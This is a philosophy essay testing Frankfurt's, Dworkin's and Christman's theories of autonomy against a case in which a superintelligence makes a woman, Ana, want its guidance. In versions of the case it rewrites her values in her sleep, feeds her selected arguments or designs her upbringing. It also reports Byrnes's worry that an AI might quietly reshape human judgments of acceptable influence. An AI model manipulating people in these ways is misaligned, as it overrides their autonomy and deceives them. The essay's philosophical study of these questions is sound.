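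In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt gave up the idea that a mental act, such as a decision, could end the regress, because a person might have reservations about that act too. He now held that she identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of her whole mind that consists only in the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". Since this is an absence and not another attitude, no further desire has to approve of it, so the regress stops.

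A lack of interest in changing also seems easy to engineer, although Frankfurt does not accept every kind. It must come from some understanding and evaluation by the person of how things are with her. The mind therefore could not meet the condition by drugging Ana until she could not examine herself. It would have to leave her able to examine herself but ensure that she never found anything she wanted to change, which it does by rewriting her standards of reflection. Frankfurt (2005) wrote that people who take themselves seriously will not simply accept whatever they find in themselves. Ana does not simply accept her wish either. She thinks about it, compares it with her idea of a good life, and finds that it fits.

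In replies to critics in 2002, Frankfurt explained that endorsing a desire, in his sense, does not require approving of it. A person need only accept it as her own, even with resignation. (Christman had complained that "identification" could mean either acknowledging a desire or approving of it.) Since resigned acceptance is enough, the engineer's task is easier still. The mind could leave Ana disliking her dependence, as long as she accepted it as part of herself and was satisfied with accepting it.

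Peeters argues that satisfaction is too weak a condition and conflicts with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic, and reads Frankfurt as wanting to draw attention to avoiding passivity in how people care about things. Ana was passive on the night the mind changed her, but the passivity that worried Frankfurt is a relation between a person and her present motives, as when the unwilling addict feels his craving overpower him. Ana has no such experience the next morning.

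### Complete and partial edits

A clumsier engineer might change less of Ana than the overnight edit does, with different results on Frankfurt's test.

| What the mind changes | Ana's state the next morning | Frankfurt's verdict on the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Her desire only | She wants guidance and wishes she did not, like the unwilling addict | Not her own |
| Her desire, and her concern about which desires move her | She follows the strongest desire without caring which it is, like the wanton | Not her own, since she takes no side |
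| Her desire and her endorsement, but not her old attachment to independence | She wants to want guidance and also wants not to | Not her own while the conflict lasts |
| Her desire, her endorsement and her standards of reflection | She wants guidance, is glad to want it and has no interest in changing | Her own |

Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires, like the divided Ana's, destroys someone as a person if it is severe enough, because she either cannot act or acts without really taking part. Yet the mind has taken less from her than it takes in the complete edit. She is still attached to her independence and objects to the new wish, and on this theory her objection prevents the wish from being hers. If the mind removes that attachment the following night, she passes Frankfurt's test. A more skilful engineer therefore does better on the test, although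 most people would say that he had done Ana a greater wrong.

A defender might answer that a skilled therapist also leaves people less divided than he found them. But if Ana is equally satisfied afterwards, Frankfurt's theory cannot distinguish a therapist who helps her settle a conflict from a superintelligence that deletes one side of it.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict faces a craving that nobody could resist, but a wish for guidance implanted by the crudest edit might be no stronger than the wish for a second glass of wine. Talbert (2009) objects in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that people often act on desires they disapprove of without being overpowered. He cites Watson's remark that a strong desire usually seduces us more than it defeats us, and notes that being seduced is rarely much of an excuse. If Ana dislikes her new wish but gives in because deciding is tiring,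 Talbert would probably say that she takes part in what she does, which would make her open to blame. But this does not show that she identifies with the wish, so Frankfurt's verdict on ownership stands.

To give Ana a free will, and not just a desire she accepts, a superintelligence would also have to make the desire depend on her endorsement of it. Eleonore Stump's *Sanctification and Frankfurt on Free Will* restates Frankfurt's conditions for free will, one of which is that a person has her first-order volitions because of her second-order volitions, directly or indirectly. If the superintelligence installed Ana's desire and her endorsement separately, they would match, but the desire would persist even if she stopped endorsing it. Ana would be in the willing addict's position, acting freely without having a free will. Making the desire depend on the endorsement would be harder than copying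 two attitudes into her brain, but a superintelligence could presumably do it.

### The other four versions

The five versions differ only in their history, so Frankfurt must judge them all the same way. If she is satisfied with her wish, it is her own. The history can matter only by affecting how she thinks now.

In the case of selected arguments, Ana's wish would pass Frankfurt's test even if the mind had lied to her, provided that she ended up satisfied, because a theory like Frankfurt's does not require a person's higher-order attitudes to be well informed. Ana might lose her satisfaction if she discovered why the mind had picked those arguments. Her wish would then stop being her own from that day, but it would not follow that it had never been hers.

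The designed upbringing passes Frankfurt's test as easily as any other. This counts in his favour, because he can call ordinary adults autonomous without having to find a difference between the superintelligence's careful plan and the plans of ambitious parents.

On Frankfurt's test, Ana's consent to the agreed change does not affect whether the new desire is hers. Before the procedure, she resembles the doctor who wants a craving that he does not have, except that she also wants the new desire to move her to act. Her earlier consent does not make the desire hers if she wakes up hating it, and if she wakes up satisfied with it, it would have been hers without the consent. Many people will think that asking first made a great difference to whether the mind respected her. Frankfurt can accept this as a fact about how the mind behaved, which does not settle whose desire it is.

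The test gives its oddest result when the mind does not use its power to rewrite Ana. The case stipulates that Ana is content, but people who reach a major decision by themselves are often ambivalent about it. Suppose she formed the wish alone, over several years, and still cannot decide whether she wants to be someone who lives like this. She would fail the test, though she would pass if the mind had rewritten her last night. Velleman gave a reason to distrust this preference for inner unity. According to Peeters, he argued that Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, fell ill because he tried to disown the hatred, not because his feelings were mixed. Frankfurt replied that disowning a desire is different from repressing it. That may answer the charge that he recommends repression, but his test still has the awkward result of favoring an edited Ana over an honestly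 uncertain one.

Frankfurt would ignore the mind's readiness to step in if it never did so. He argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for what she does even though someone would have forced her to do it if she had wavered. The verdicts would also be the same if Ana wanted to farm.

### Why Frankfurt accepts the result

Frankfurt considered manipulation in his 1971 paper, where he says that some other agency may be responsible for a person's having a free will. In a footnote, he adds that someone may have deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and that both of them may then be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible. On this view, the mind's guilt would not make Ana's wish any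 less her own.

However, Frankfurt writes at one point that a person exercises freedom of the will in securing the agreement between his will and his second-order volitions, and that he may feel a lack of freedom if he knows that the agreement is "not his own doing". Pomona College's teaching notes on the paper raise the question of whether it matters how the agreement comes about. In Ana's case, the mind brought it about for her. But Frankfurt also says that some people who want to be kind are kind without any effort, so he cannot have meant that everyone must bring about the agreement through their own work.

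In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt considered two ways a devil or neurologist might control somebody's mind. The controller might intervene all the time, producing each of the subject's thoughts and movements separately. Frankfurt thought that such a subject would be a puppet and not a person at all, because nothing in him would connect one moment to the next. Alternatively, the controller might give the subject a stable character and then mostly leave him alone. The subject would respond to events from that character, and he could be morally responsible for what he did. In his 2002 reply to John Martin Fischer, Frankfurt repeated that a manipulator can give someone a new character and that the person is then responsible for the conduct it leads to. He added that a person's desires and attitudes are hers only if they are reasonably well integrated with the rest of her mind.

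The overnight edit counts as giving Ana a stable character. It would count as making her a puppet if the mind had to return every few hours to remove a doubt, because her satisfaction would then depend on the mind's continuing work. So a judge does have to ask one question about causes, which is whether the mind is still intervening. Frankfurt can say that this question is about what sustains her attitudes now, not where they came from. But he doesn't say how often the mind can intervene before Ana becomes a puppet, and a mind that makes one small correction a year would be a hard case for him.

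His main reason for ignoring origins is that circumstances we do not control shape all of us. In the reply to Fischer he concludes that it does not matter whether the causes are natural forces or another person's designs. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, survey the replies to such cases and place Frankfurt's among the most uncompromising, because he denies that manipulation even reduces a person's responsibility. They quote an earlier passage, about people who act to gain a benefit or escape an injury, in which he says that the origin of the conditions that led to a choice affects neither how autonomous the choice is nor how freely the person acts. He was therefore making a claim about autonomy as well as responsibility.

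A case without a manipulator lends some support to the second half of Frankfurt's argument. De Marco and Cyr describe a gentle woman who wakes up and decides to kill her neighbour because an electromagnetic storm reversed her values while she slept. They model her on Mele's Sally, whose values a team of psychologists replaced with those of a killer called Chuck. If the storm's victim seems no more responsible than Sally, then Sally's lack of responsibility cannot be due to somebody having intended the change, and Frankfurt is right that design as such makes no difference. But one could accept this and still conclude that both women have lost their autonomy, because both had their existing values removed.

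Michael McKenna helps more directly by pointing to radical changes in ordinary life. New parents and religious converts sometimes report that their values changed in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and few people conclude that the new values belong to somebody else. These examples count against the idea that a sudden, uncontrolled change always produces alien desires. They are weaker evidence about the overnight edit, since a convert usually keeps many of her old standards and can use them to question her conversion.

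Other defences work better for responsibility than for autonomy. Talbert thinks Frankfurt's appeal to ever-higher desires invites the complaint about origins, because each level seems to need authority from the one above. He suggests looking instead at what a person treats as a reason. If someone knowingly injures you to satisfy a trivial desire, she shows that your welfare matters little to her, and you can resent that without knowing how she became so callous. This explains well how a manipulated person could deserve blame, but whether Ana's wish is her own is a different question from whether she bears anyone ill will. Fischer suggests that when people hesitate to hold manipulated agents responsible, they are noticing a lack of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. If he is right, Frankfurt may be right about responsibility but wrong about autonomy.

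### Cyr's defence from a science-fiction story

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) gives the fullest defence of Frankfurt's argument about circumstances, and builds it around Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Egan's narrator, Mark, loses the ability to feel pleasure after treatment for a brain tumour at twelve. Nearly two decades later, a doctor fits him with an artificial network based on records of the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he enjoys everything, including bad music, because the network combines all their tastes. He then receives software that lets him adjust his own preferences, and uses it to fall in love with a woman called Julia. He worries that the choice was not really his, but eventually decides that his position is much like everyone else's, since all people have to make a life out of what evolution, their parents and chance have given them.

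Cyr turns this thought into an argument. If a person ever acts freely, there must be a first time she does so. She cannot have controlled the character she acted from that first time, because that would have required an earlier free act. So either nobody is ever free or a person can act freely from a character she did not control. Cyr rejects the first option because it demands an impossible, endless series of earlier choices. He concludes that manipulated people who meet Frankfurt's conditions can also act freely.

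One objection is that Mark knows where his tastes came from, while the victim of a secret manipulation does not. Cyr answers that ordinary people do not know the exact sources of their characters either, so a theory that required such knowledge would imply that almost everybody is unfree. This seems right, but not knowing how one's character formed is different from having false beliefs about it, and Ana may well believe she reached her wish by thinking.

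Cyr's main argument shows that lack of control over one's character does not by itself rule out freedom, but not that every way of getting a character is harmless. A child's first character replaces nothing, whereas Ana already had values and was living by them when the mind overwrote them. Someone could accept everything Cyr says about first free acts and still hold that destroying an adult's values is a separate kind of interference. His argument is therefore a much stronger defence of the designed upbringing than of the overnight edit.

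Mark is also an imperfect stand-in for the edited Ana. He agrees to the operation, and the network leaves him with a very wide range of possible tastes, which he narrows by his own choices. Cyr says the story is not strictly a case of manipulation. The mind, by contrast, gives Ana a set of attitudes designed to agree with one another and lead to a single conclusion.

Cyr accepts that manipulation makes a person less free. He compares freedom to a tennis player's control over her serve, which improves with experience, and he thinks a manipulated person has less control over her conduct because she had less control over what she is like. She can become freer by evaluating her starting point and reshaping it. His position is more believable than Frankfurt's, but it gives up Frankfurt's claim that origins do not affect even the degree of autonomy. It also helps the edited Ana less than it seems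 to, because she would have to evaluate her starting point by the standards that the mind wrote for her, and by those standards nothing needs to change.

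## Dworkin's requirement that endorsement be independent

Ana's wish passes Frankfurt's test after the overnight edit because the test doesn't depend on where her endorsement came from. Gerald Dworkin began with much the same picture of the mind, in which people have desires about their desires, but he added a condition on how a person comes to endorse what she wants. His interest was partly practical. In his 1976 article *Autonomy and Behavior Control*, he raised the possibility that techniques for controlling behaviour differ in how, and how much, they affect autonomy. He thought these differences, if they exist, could be crucial in deciding what people may do to one another.

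### Authenticity and procedural independence

Dworkin gave the full wording of this theory in 1981. A person is autonomous if she identifies with her desires, goals and values, and if no influence has made this identification "in some way alien to the individual". The first condition, which Dworkin calls authenticity, is close to Frankfurt's test. Dworkin adds the second, which he calls procedural independence.

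Samantha Vice (1999), in her thesis *Personal Autonomy*, illustrates the requirement with a wife who sincerely dedicates her life to her husband's comfort because nobody made her aware that she could live differently. She is content and identifies with her desire. In Dworkin's terms, the desire is "hers" because it belongs to her history, but it is not "her own".

Procedural independence can't require that Ana's motives have no source outside her, because nobody's motives meet that standard. Vice therefore reads it as ruling out only certain influences, and she lists force, manipulation, deception and brainwashing. She also excludes people whose mental capacities fall below some threshold. Dworkin described the task as separating influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from those that "promote and improve them". A good teacher, for example, influences her pupils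 a great deal, and they usually reflect better afterwards.

As Christman reports in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), Irving Thalberg objected that requiring procedural independence restarts the regress that Frankfurt's theory faced. Dworkin can avoid the regress by treating the requirement as a condition on what caused Ana's endorsement, since a cause can be harmless whether or not she approves of it. But he then has to say which causes are harmless.

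Any reasonable list of influences compatible with procedural independence would exclude the overnight edit. Ana identifies with her wish for guidance when she wakes up, so she meets the authenticity condition. But she lacks procedural independence, because the superintelligence produced that identification by rewriting her while she slept. The same would be true if it had made her want to farm. Dworkin does not object to deference as such. He wrote that an autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave", and he thought that a theory which excluded living as God or the community directs would make loyalty and love incompatible with autonomy. However, he expected people who regularly examine their own values to be suspicious of authority, so a sudden wish for guidance in someone like Ana might be a reason to investigate its history, though it would not prove anything by itself.

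### Why Dworkin dropped identification

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin redefined autonomy as a capacity. In the definition Vice quotes, an autonomous person can reflect critically on her first-order desires and either identify with them or change them in light of her higher-order preferences. She doesn't have to identify with any of them, as long as she can ask whether she should.

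One reason for the change, according to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy, was the objection that people do not approve of everything that is authentically theirs. Another was that identification comes and goes easily, whereas Dworkin wanted to assess long stretches of a person's life. If Ana approves of her wish on Monday, doubts it on Tuesday and approves again on Wednesday, the original formula seems to make her autonomous, then not, then autonomous again. Finally, Dworkin came to think that the harm of brainwashing lies in interference with the victim's ability to make or reject identifications, rather than in the identifications themselves.

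Vice thinks the revision was a mistake, because a person can have a capacity and never use it. Her example is Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, who is intelligent enough to reflect but comes under the control of someone who prevents her from living by her conclusions. Isabel would still count as autonomous on the capacity formula. So would Ana if she handed over her decisions and never again asked whether she wanted to live that way, at least until she lost the ability to ask. Vice also doubts that Dworkin needed the revision, since someone can identify with a desire for years without reconsidering it each time she acts.

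Under Frankfurt's test, an undecided Ana fails and an edited Ana passes. The revision removes this awkward result, because Ana can be undecided and still have the capacity to decide.

| Version | Authenticity plus independence | Capacity to reflect and revise |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight edit | Fails, because rewriting produced her endorsement | Passes if she can still examine and change her desires |
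| Selected arguments | Depends on whether choosing arguments for their effect subverts her reflection | Passes |
| Designed upbringing | Depends on whether it trained her reflection or subverted it | Passes if she learned to question her desires |
| Agreed change | Probably passes if nothing subverted her consent | Passes if the capacity survives the change |
| Unused power | Passes if she endorses the wish | Passes even if she is undecided |

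### Whether the capacity formula misses the overnight edit

Read alone, the capacity formula does not account for what happened to Ana the night before. If she wakes up able to question her wish and to give it up, she has the capacity. Vice cites Alfred Mele's remark that autonomy now seems a "wholly internal matter", since people can have the relevant abilities however they came by them.

The book as a whole is less clear. Dworkin still discusses procedural independence about ninety pages before the formula that omits it, so he may have meant the formula only as a summary. If the old condition still holds, the edit fails as before, but it is not obvious what the condition would now apply to. It originally required Ana's identification to be independent. If she no longer needs to identify with anything, the condition can apply only to her capacity, which the mind may not have altered.

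Dworkin's remark about brainwashing suggests another objection to the edit, which is that the mind arguably interfered with Ana's capacity to reflect during the night, when she could not reject what it was doing. But an anaesthetist also suspends a patient's capacity to reflect for a few hours, and nobody doubts the patient's later preferences for that reason. Unlike the anaesthetist, the mind used those hours to change what Ana wants, but that is a fact about the origin of her wish, which the capacity formula leaves out.

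A defender could instead deny that Ana's capacity survived. Christman imagines a hypnotist who tells his subject to go on identifying with a desire even after learning about the hypnosis. That subject has lost the ability to change his mind, and Ana would have lost it too if the mind had made her wish immune to every reason and discovery. A subtler edit would leave her open to persuasion but change her standards, so that she would rarely find objections convincing. She would still revise her desires in light of her higher-order preferences, as the formula requires, though the mind wrote those preferences. A defender can't easily insist that she is unable to revise them, because most parents would never give up loving their children, whatever anyone told them, and we don't conclude that they are unable to think about it.

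The capacity formula is therefore enough to show that a crude edit, which locks the wish in place, violates autonomy. Showing the same of a skilful edit also requires Dworkin's older condition, procedural independence. The verdict on a skilful edit then depends entirely on which influences subvert reflection.

### Looking for a principle behind the list

Dworkin wanted an answer to this question that was not ad hoc. A list of forbidden techniques is a poor defence against a superintelligence, which could invent techniques not on the list. The word "subvert" doesn't add much either, since defining it as making a person less self-governing would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that independence may have no fixed meaning until we know what kind self-rule requires.

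Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, points out that an overly demanding theory denies authority to people whose decisions deserve respect, while an undemanding one extends the protection of autonomy to harmful decisions that don't merit it. A good principle would rule out the overnight edit, permit ordinary teaching and settle whether the selected arguments are acceptable.

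These arguments are a hard test because all of them are sound. A sound argument can show a reason to do something without showing that the reasons for doing it outweigh the reasons against. Suppose Ana has ten good reasons to hand over her decisions and ten equally good reasons to keep them. If the mind presents nine reasons for handing them over and two for keeping them, everything it tells her is true, but she may still wrongly conclude that the case for handing them over is stronger.

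Deception is the most familiar candidate for the principle. It explains why lying to Ana would undermine her endorsement, since she would be responding to a situation that doesn't exist. It also covers the selected arguments if she assumes they are a fair sample and the mind encouraged her to assume it, even if every statement she heard was true. But the mind could tell her that its selection is incomplete. She would then have no false belief about the sample, and she might still be moved more by the nine reasons in front of her than by the eight she has never heard. Deception is also a weak explanation of what is wrong with the overnight edit, because even if Ana falsely believes that she reached her wish by thinking, that belief didn't produce the wish.

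Concealment looks more promising, because Ana does not know why the mind picks the arguments it does, but many harmless influences are also concealed. Teachers seldom say why they chose an example, and a friend who wants Ana to apply for a job may tactfully keep that hope to herself. A stricter version would condemn only influences that work because they are hidden. On that version, the mind's secrecy matters if Ana would have asked for the other side had it explained its purpose at the start, but not if she would have gone on listening. Openness doesn't make an influence safe, though, since Christman's hypnotist can tell his subject everything and still control him.

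Concealment might also be wrong in a different way. Christman reports Thomas Hill's distinction between the psychological condition of governing oneself and the right to have others respect it. Parents who secretly buy their adolescent daughter's clothes and choose where she lives violate that right, even though she can still form her own tastes. The superintelligence may have shown Ana similar disrespect by managing what she heard, but her wish could still be her own.

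The remaining candidate is influence that does not work by giving reasons. This criterion identifies exactly what is wrong with the overnight edit, since the mind gave Ana no reason for anything. It does not count the selected arguments as a threat to her independence, because each gave her a reason and she judged it for herself. One could object that the selection was not itself a reason, and that it explains her wish as much as the arguments do. But the arguments people hear always depend on something other than reasons, such as the school they went to or the person they sat next to at dinner. The criterion would also condemn many influences that most people welcome, such as music, affection and a sunny morning, which change what people want without offering them arguments.

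*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives a small example that none of the three criteria catches. A hurried customer of a food delivery service would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The service puts up a large sign showing what is most popular in the area, and the customer, worried about missing out, orders that instead. The sign is truthful and in plain view, and popularity is some evidence that a restaurant is good, but the customer would not stand by the choice after a few minutes' thought.

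### Byrnes's argument that no line has been found

Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, suspects that the search for a principle will fail. He wanted to define manipulation precisely enough to make an AI averse to it, but found no proposal that distinguishes manipulation from good counsel.

His explanation is that the ordinary idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. When people call an action manipulated, he thinks, they trace its cause to someone else's will instead of the actor's own and treat each will as uncaused, though everyone's desires have earlier causes. The better an observer can predict Ana, the less sense it makes to say that some of her wishes begin with her, and a superintelligence could predict her very well. Byrnes adds that the words "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval or disapproval. People tend to call an influence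 counsel if they like it and manipulation if they don't, which is little help when the influence also determines what they will like.

Byrnes then considers the alternatives. One could rule out any influence that changes what Ana would otherwise have wanted, but telling her a plain fact can also do that. Penalising large effects on her goals would also penalise some good advice. He takes more seriously the test of whether an influence moves her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. But he is unsure that such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it. An AI could also learn from people's judgments about which influences are acceptable, but Byrnes worries that an AI with aims of its own might slowly shift those judgments while describing what it does as helpful advice.

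His conclusion is, as he says, a guess. The failure of several proposals doesn't show that every proposal must fail, and there is a good reply to his point about free will. A thermometer's reading always has causes, but if somebody holds a lighter under the bulb, the reading stops depending on the temperature of the room. We can see that difference without believing that a proper reading is uncaused. Similarly, Ana's wish might depend on considerations that bear on her life or only on what the mind wrote into her brain, and these are different kinds of causes.

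This reply handles the overnight edit better than the selected arguments. Each selected argument is correct, but a person who hears only these would be wrong to assume they represent all the relevant arguments.

One could also answer that people can usually tell manipulation from advice well enough, even without a sharp line between them. This may satisfy a judge who has to decide about Ana, but it's less reassuring to an engineer, because a system that gains by influencing people has a reason to look for forms of influence that a blurred line doesn't rule out.

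### Koralus's proposal for AI that supports inquiry

Koralus instead asks what kind of outside influence leaves a person in charge of her own judgments. He answers that it doesn't matter who raises a question, as long as considering it helps her towards a view that would, by her own lights, survive an appropriate range of further questions. He calls this state erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. For example, people who define knowledge as justified true belief may hear the familiar puzzle of a man who looks at a watch at noon and sees that it shows noon, without realising that the watch is broken. His belief is true and justified, but most people deny that he knows the time, and they abandon the definition. The change of mind is their own even though a philosopher supplied the story.

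Koralus proposes that AI advisers should work like good philosophy tutors. A tutor makes sure that a student has met the main positions and faced the questions that matter to them. The tutor's opinion affects which questions come up, but the student may not know what it is at first and may end up disagreeing with it. The AI's questions would come from communities of inquirers that the user chooses to join, and the user, not a company or a government, would control the system. Koralus is wary of central control partly because personalised influence is hard to challenge in public. If everyone is steered differently, people have no shared experience to complain about.

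This gives a more useful way to judge the selected arguments than any of the three criteria. The mind withheld eight good reasons for Ana to make her own decisions. If she would still want its guidance after considering them, her wish does not depend on her ignorance of them. If she would change her mind, she holds her wish only because nobody raised them. Koralus would also ask about the mind's purpose. He concedes that a sophist can look very like a philosopher, since both ask questions and point things out, so he requires the adviser to aim at supporting the person's inquiry. A mind that chose its arguments to produce a particular desire fails that requirement even if the desire is robust.

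The proposal also partly answers one of Byrnes's objections. Byrnes rejected the idea of an AI that provides information but has no stake in what people end up wanting, arguing that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands. But a tutor can care whether Ana understands the case for independence without caring whether she accepts it. This works best for a question like hers, which may have no single right answer. On a factual question, the adviser will want her to believe the truth, as would a sincere conspiracy theorist.

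Koralus admits that nobody can finally settle which questions belong in the appropriate range. If a superintelligence chose the range for Ana, it would regain most of the power that the tutor model is supposed to take away, so it is important that she can choose the communities herself. The overnight edit is a harder case for him, because Ana would answer every question by standards the superintelligence had written. A view that survives a person's questioning is good evidence of self-government only if the standards she applies are her own, and Dworkin required procedural independence to try to guarantee that they are.

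## Christman's test of how the person would view the preference's history

Dworkin never found a general principle for telling which influences leave a person's endorsement her own. John Christman's approach was to let the person judge the influence herself, so his theory doesn't need a list of forbidden techniques. His test is whether Ana would still accept her wish for the mind's guidance if she knew how she had come to have it.

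Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she does not hold it autonomously. The ability to reflect, which is all Dworkin's later formula required, would not be enough to make the devotion her own.

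### The three conditions of 1991

Christman first published the theory in 1991, and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

- she did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
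- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman objects to judging autonomy only by how well a person's desires fit together, because brainwashers could coherently manipulate even an entire life. He therefore looks at how a desire forms. He sets a low standard of rationality, requiring only that a person's beliefs have no manifest contradictions and that their preferences be consistently ordered. He thinks that requiring objectively good reasons for the desire would separate autonomy from the decisions real people make.

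Ana slept through the overnight edit, so the judge must ask what she would have done if she had been awake, understood what the mind was doing and been able to stop it. She had run her own affairs for years and would almost certainly have stopped it. Her wish therefore fails the test, however well she can reflect today. A wish to farm would fail for the same reason.

The selected arguments are a harder case, because the verdict depends on how much of the process Ana considers. Christman's *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991) allows any level of description that a person can grasp, as long as it doesn't plainly contradict a true description at a deeper level. "I heard good arguments and they convinced me" meets that standard, since it leaves out the mind's selection without denying it. Ana would not have resisted the process under that description. If the description had included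 the selection, she might have asked to hear the other side. A stricter rule would require the description to include whatever explains why she holds this desire and not the opposite one. That rule seems to be in the spirit of the theory, since the torture matters in the revolutionary's case because nothing else explains her devotion.

The designed upbringing raises a different problem, because a newborn cannot resist anything and has no values from which we could infer what she would have resisted. Christman says his model is for adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, and admits that this is a highly artificial assumption. But he also thinks adults can look back on their upbringing. An adult would not be autonomous relative to much of their character if they found that it came from practices they would not want to have shaped them, or if their conditioning prevented them from thinking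 clearly about those practices. So Ana, as an adult, would judge her own upbringing.

The agreed change passes because of an exception Christman makes in the same article. Someone may autonomously choose to expose herself to factors that inhibit reflection, provided no such factors affected the choice. Ana's wish also passes in the case of unused power, because she formed it by her own thinking and the mind's ability to interfere is not part of how the wish developed.

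### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

Mele objected that these conditions concern only the way a desire develops. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) explains that a desire that developed acceptably would therefore count as autonomous for as long as the person had it. Mele's counterexample is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. She succeeds, but later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. She judges it best to get rid of the desire immediately, but she can't. Nothing was wrong with how the desire developed, yet she now has it against her own judgment.

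Mele therefore proposed the further condition that a person does not autonomously possess a desire during any period in which she rationally judges that it would be best to shed it but cannot. He also noticed that Christman's rationality requirement applied only to reflection on how the desire developed, so a person could meet it while being thoroughly irrational now. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well, which Mele called a step in a promising direction.

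Ana could easily end up in Alice's position after the agreed change. Suppose the mind chooses badly for two years, and Ana decides she should take her decisions back but cannot stop wanting its guidance. On the 1991 conditions, her wish for guidance is still autonomous because she consented to the process that produced it. Mele's condition implies, more plausibly, that she acquired the wish autonomously but no longer has it autonomously. The condition doesn't help with the overnight edit, however, because the edited Ana never judges that she should be rid of her wish.

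In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) replied by rewording his conditions and extending them from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. He acknowledged two remaining problems. First, accidental factors can affect any imagined test. For example, Ana might stop the edit at two in the morning only because she was frightened and half asleep. Second, a person's attitude to a trait may differ from her attitude to how she acquired it. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates how her teacher taught her.

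In his later work, Christman required that an autonomous person be able to alter the traits she feels alienated from, which addresses Alice's case. He did not require that she be able to change all her traits. Rodríguez Apólito (2020) reports in *Limiting Heteronomy* that Christman thought many people could stop being devoted to their children only at great psychological cost, and that he did not see this as a threat to their autonomy.

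### The five conditions of 2009

The piano example helps to explain the biggest change in the theory. By the time of his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman was no longer asking whether a person would have resisted the process. He asked whether she would reject the resulting trait once she had considered the process. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the new conditions, which apply to a person's basic organising values and commitments. Ana's wish to hand over her major decisions is presumably one of these. In outline:

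1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the trait, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the trait and on her other basic motives.
3. We imagine her reflecting on the trait critically and at length, under a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it.
4. After this reflection she would not be alienated from the trait. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable life story organised by her "diachronic practical identity", which means roughly the values and commitments that hold her life together over time.
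5. No reflection-distorting factors constrain the reflection we are imagining.

Christman presents the conditions as generally sufficient for autonomy. Alienation, in his sense, combines a judgment with a feeling. He describes an alienated person as someone who feels that a trait constricts her like an external force, and who wants to reject it and resist its effects.

Christman preferred non-alienation to identification because he found "identification" ambiguous. It can mean acknowledging a trait, which is not enough for autonomy, or wholeheartedly approving of it, which is too much to ask of most people. He thinks ironic acceptance of one's inner tensions is inevitable and may even be healthy. Ana could find her wish slightly embarrassing and still be autonomous in having it.

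The history Ana considers need not be complete. Rodríguez Apólito quotes Christman's standard that the account be "minimally adequate", meaning consistent with accepted evidence and known causal sequences. If evidence of the edit exists, this standard is enough to correct Ana's belief that she reached her wish by thinking. But like the 1991 rule, it doesn't clearly require anyone to mention that the mind selected her arguments.

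After the overnight edit, Ana has the competence and the general capacity that Christman requires. The judge must then imagine telling her the truth. If the mind left her old hatred of secret interference in place, she would probably be horrified and feel that the wish was not hers, so the wish would fail the test. But she might instead react as the pianist does to her teacher. She would deplore what the mind did but keep the wish because she likes her new life, and the wish would pass. The edit failed the 1991 test because Ana would have resisted it, whereas the wish can pass the 2009 test even if she disapproves of what the mind did.

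| Version | The history Ana considers | The wish passes if | The wish fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight edit | The mind rewrote her while she slept | She can accept the wish in spite of its origin | She feels that the wish belongs to the mind |
| Selected arguments | The mind chose each argument for its effect on her | She still finds the arguments convincing | She feels steered and wants to be rid of the wish |
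| Designed upbringing | The mind planned her childhood to produce the wish | She can live with having been planned | The plan makes her character seem foreign to her |
| Agreed change | She consented, and the mind did what it had described | She is at ease with the result | She wakes up hating the wish |
| Unused power | She thought about it for years | She accepts the wish, even with mixed feelings | She repudiates it when she reviews how it grew |

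The change Ana agreed to no longer passes automatically. Under Christman's 1991 test, her clear-headed consent was enough for it to pass, but under the 2009 test her consent is only one of the facts she considers. She could give it full weight and still repudiate the preference it led to.

### Whose reflection counts

The 1991 conditions are about whether Ana "would not have resisted" the process, which most naturally refers to her as she was when it began. The 2009 conditions are about whether she would be alienated now. Christman's change of wording therefore also changed whether the earlier or the later Ana's attitude counts. This can reverse the result for the overnight edit, because Ana would have resisted it beforehand but may be perfectly content afterwards.

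There is a good case for listening to the earlier Ana, since hers are the values the mind overwrote. But people often disapprove in advance of desires they later come to treasure. Christman addresses this worry in a footnote to his 1991 article in *Ethics*, saying that what matters is a person's attitude to how she came to be in love, not to the person she ends up loving. On that reading, the earlier Ana can object to the mind's rewriting her in her sleep, but not to the desire for guidance itself.

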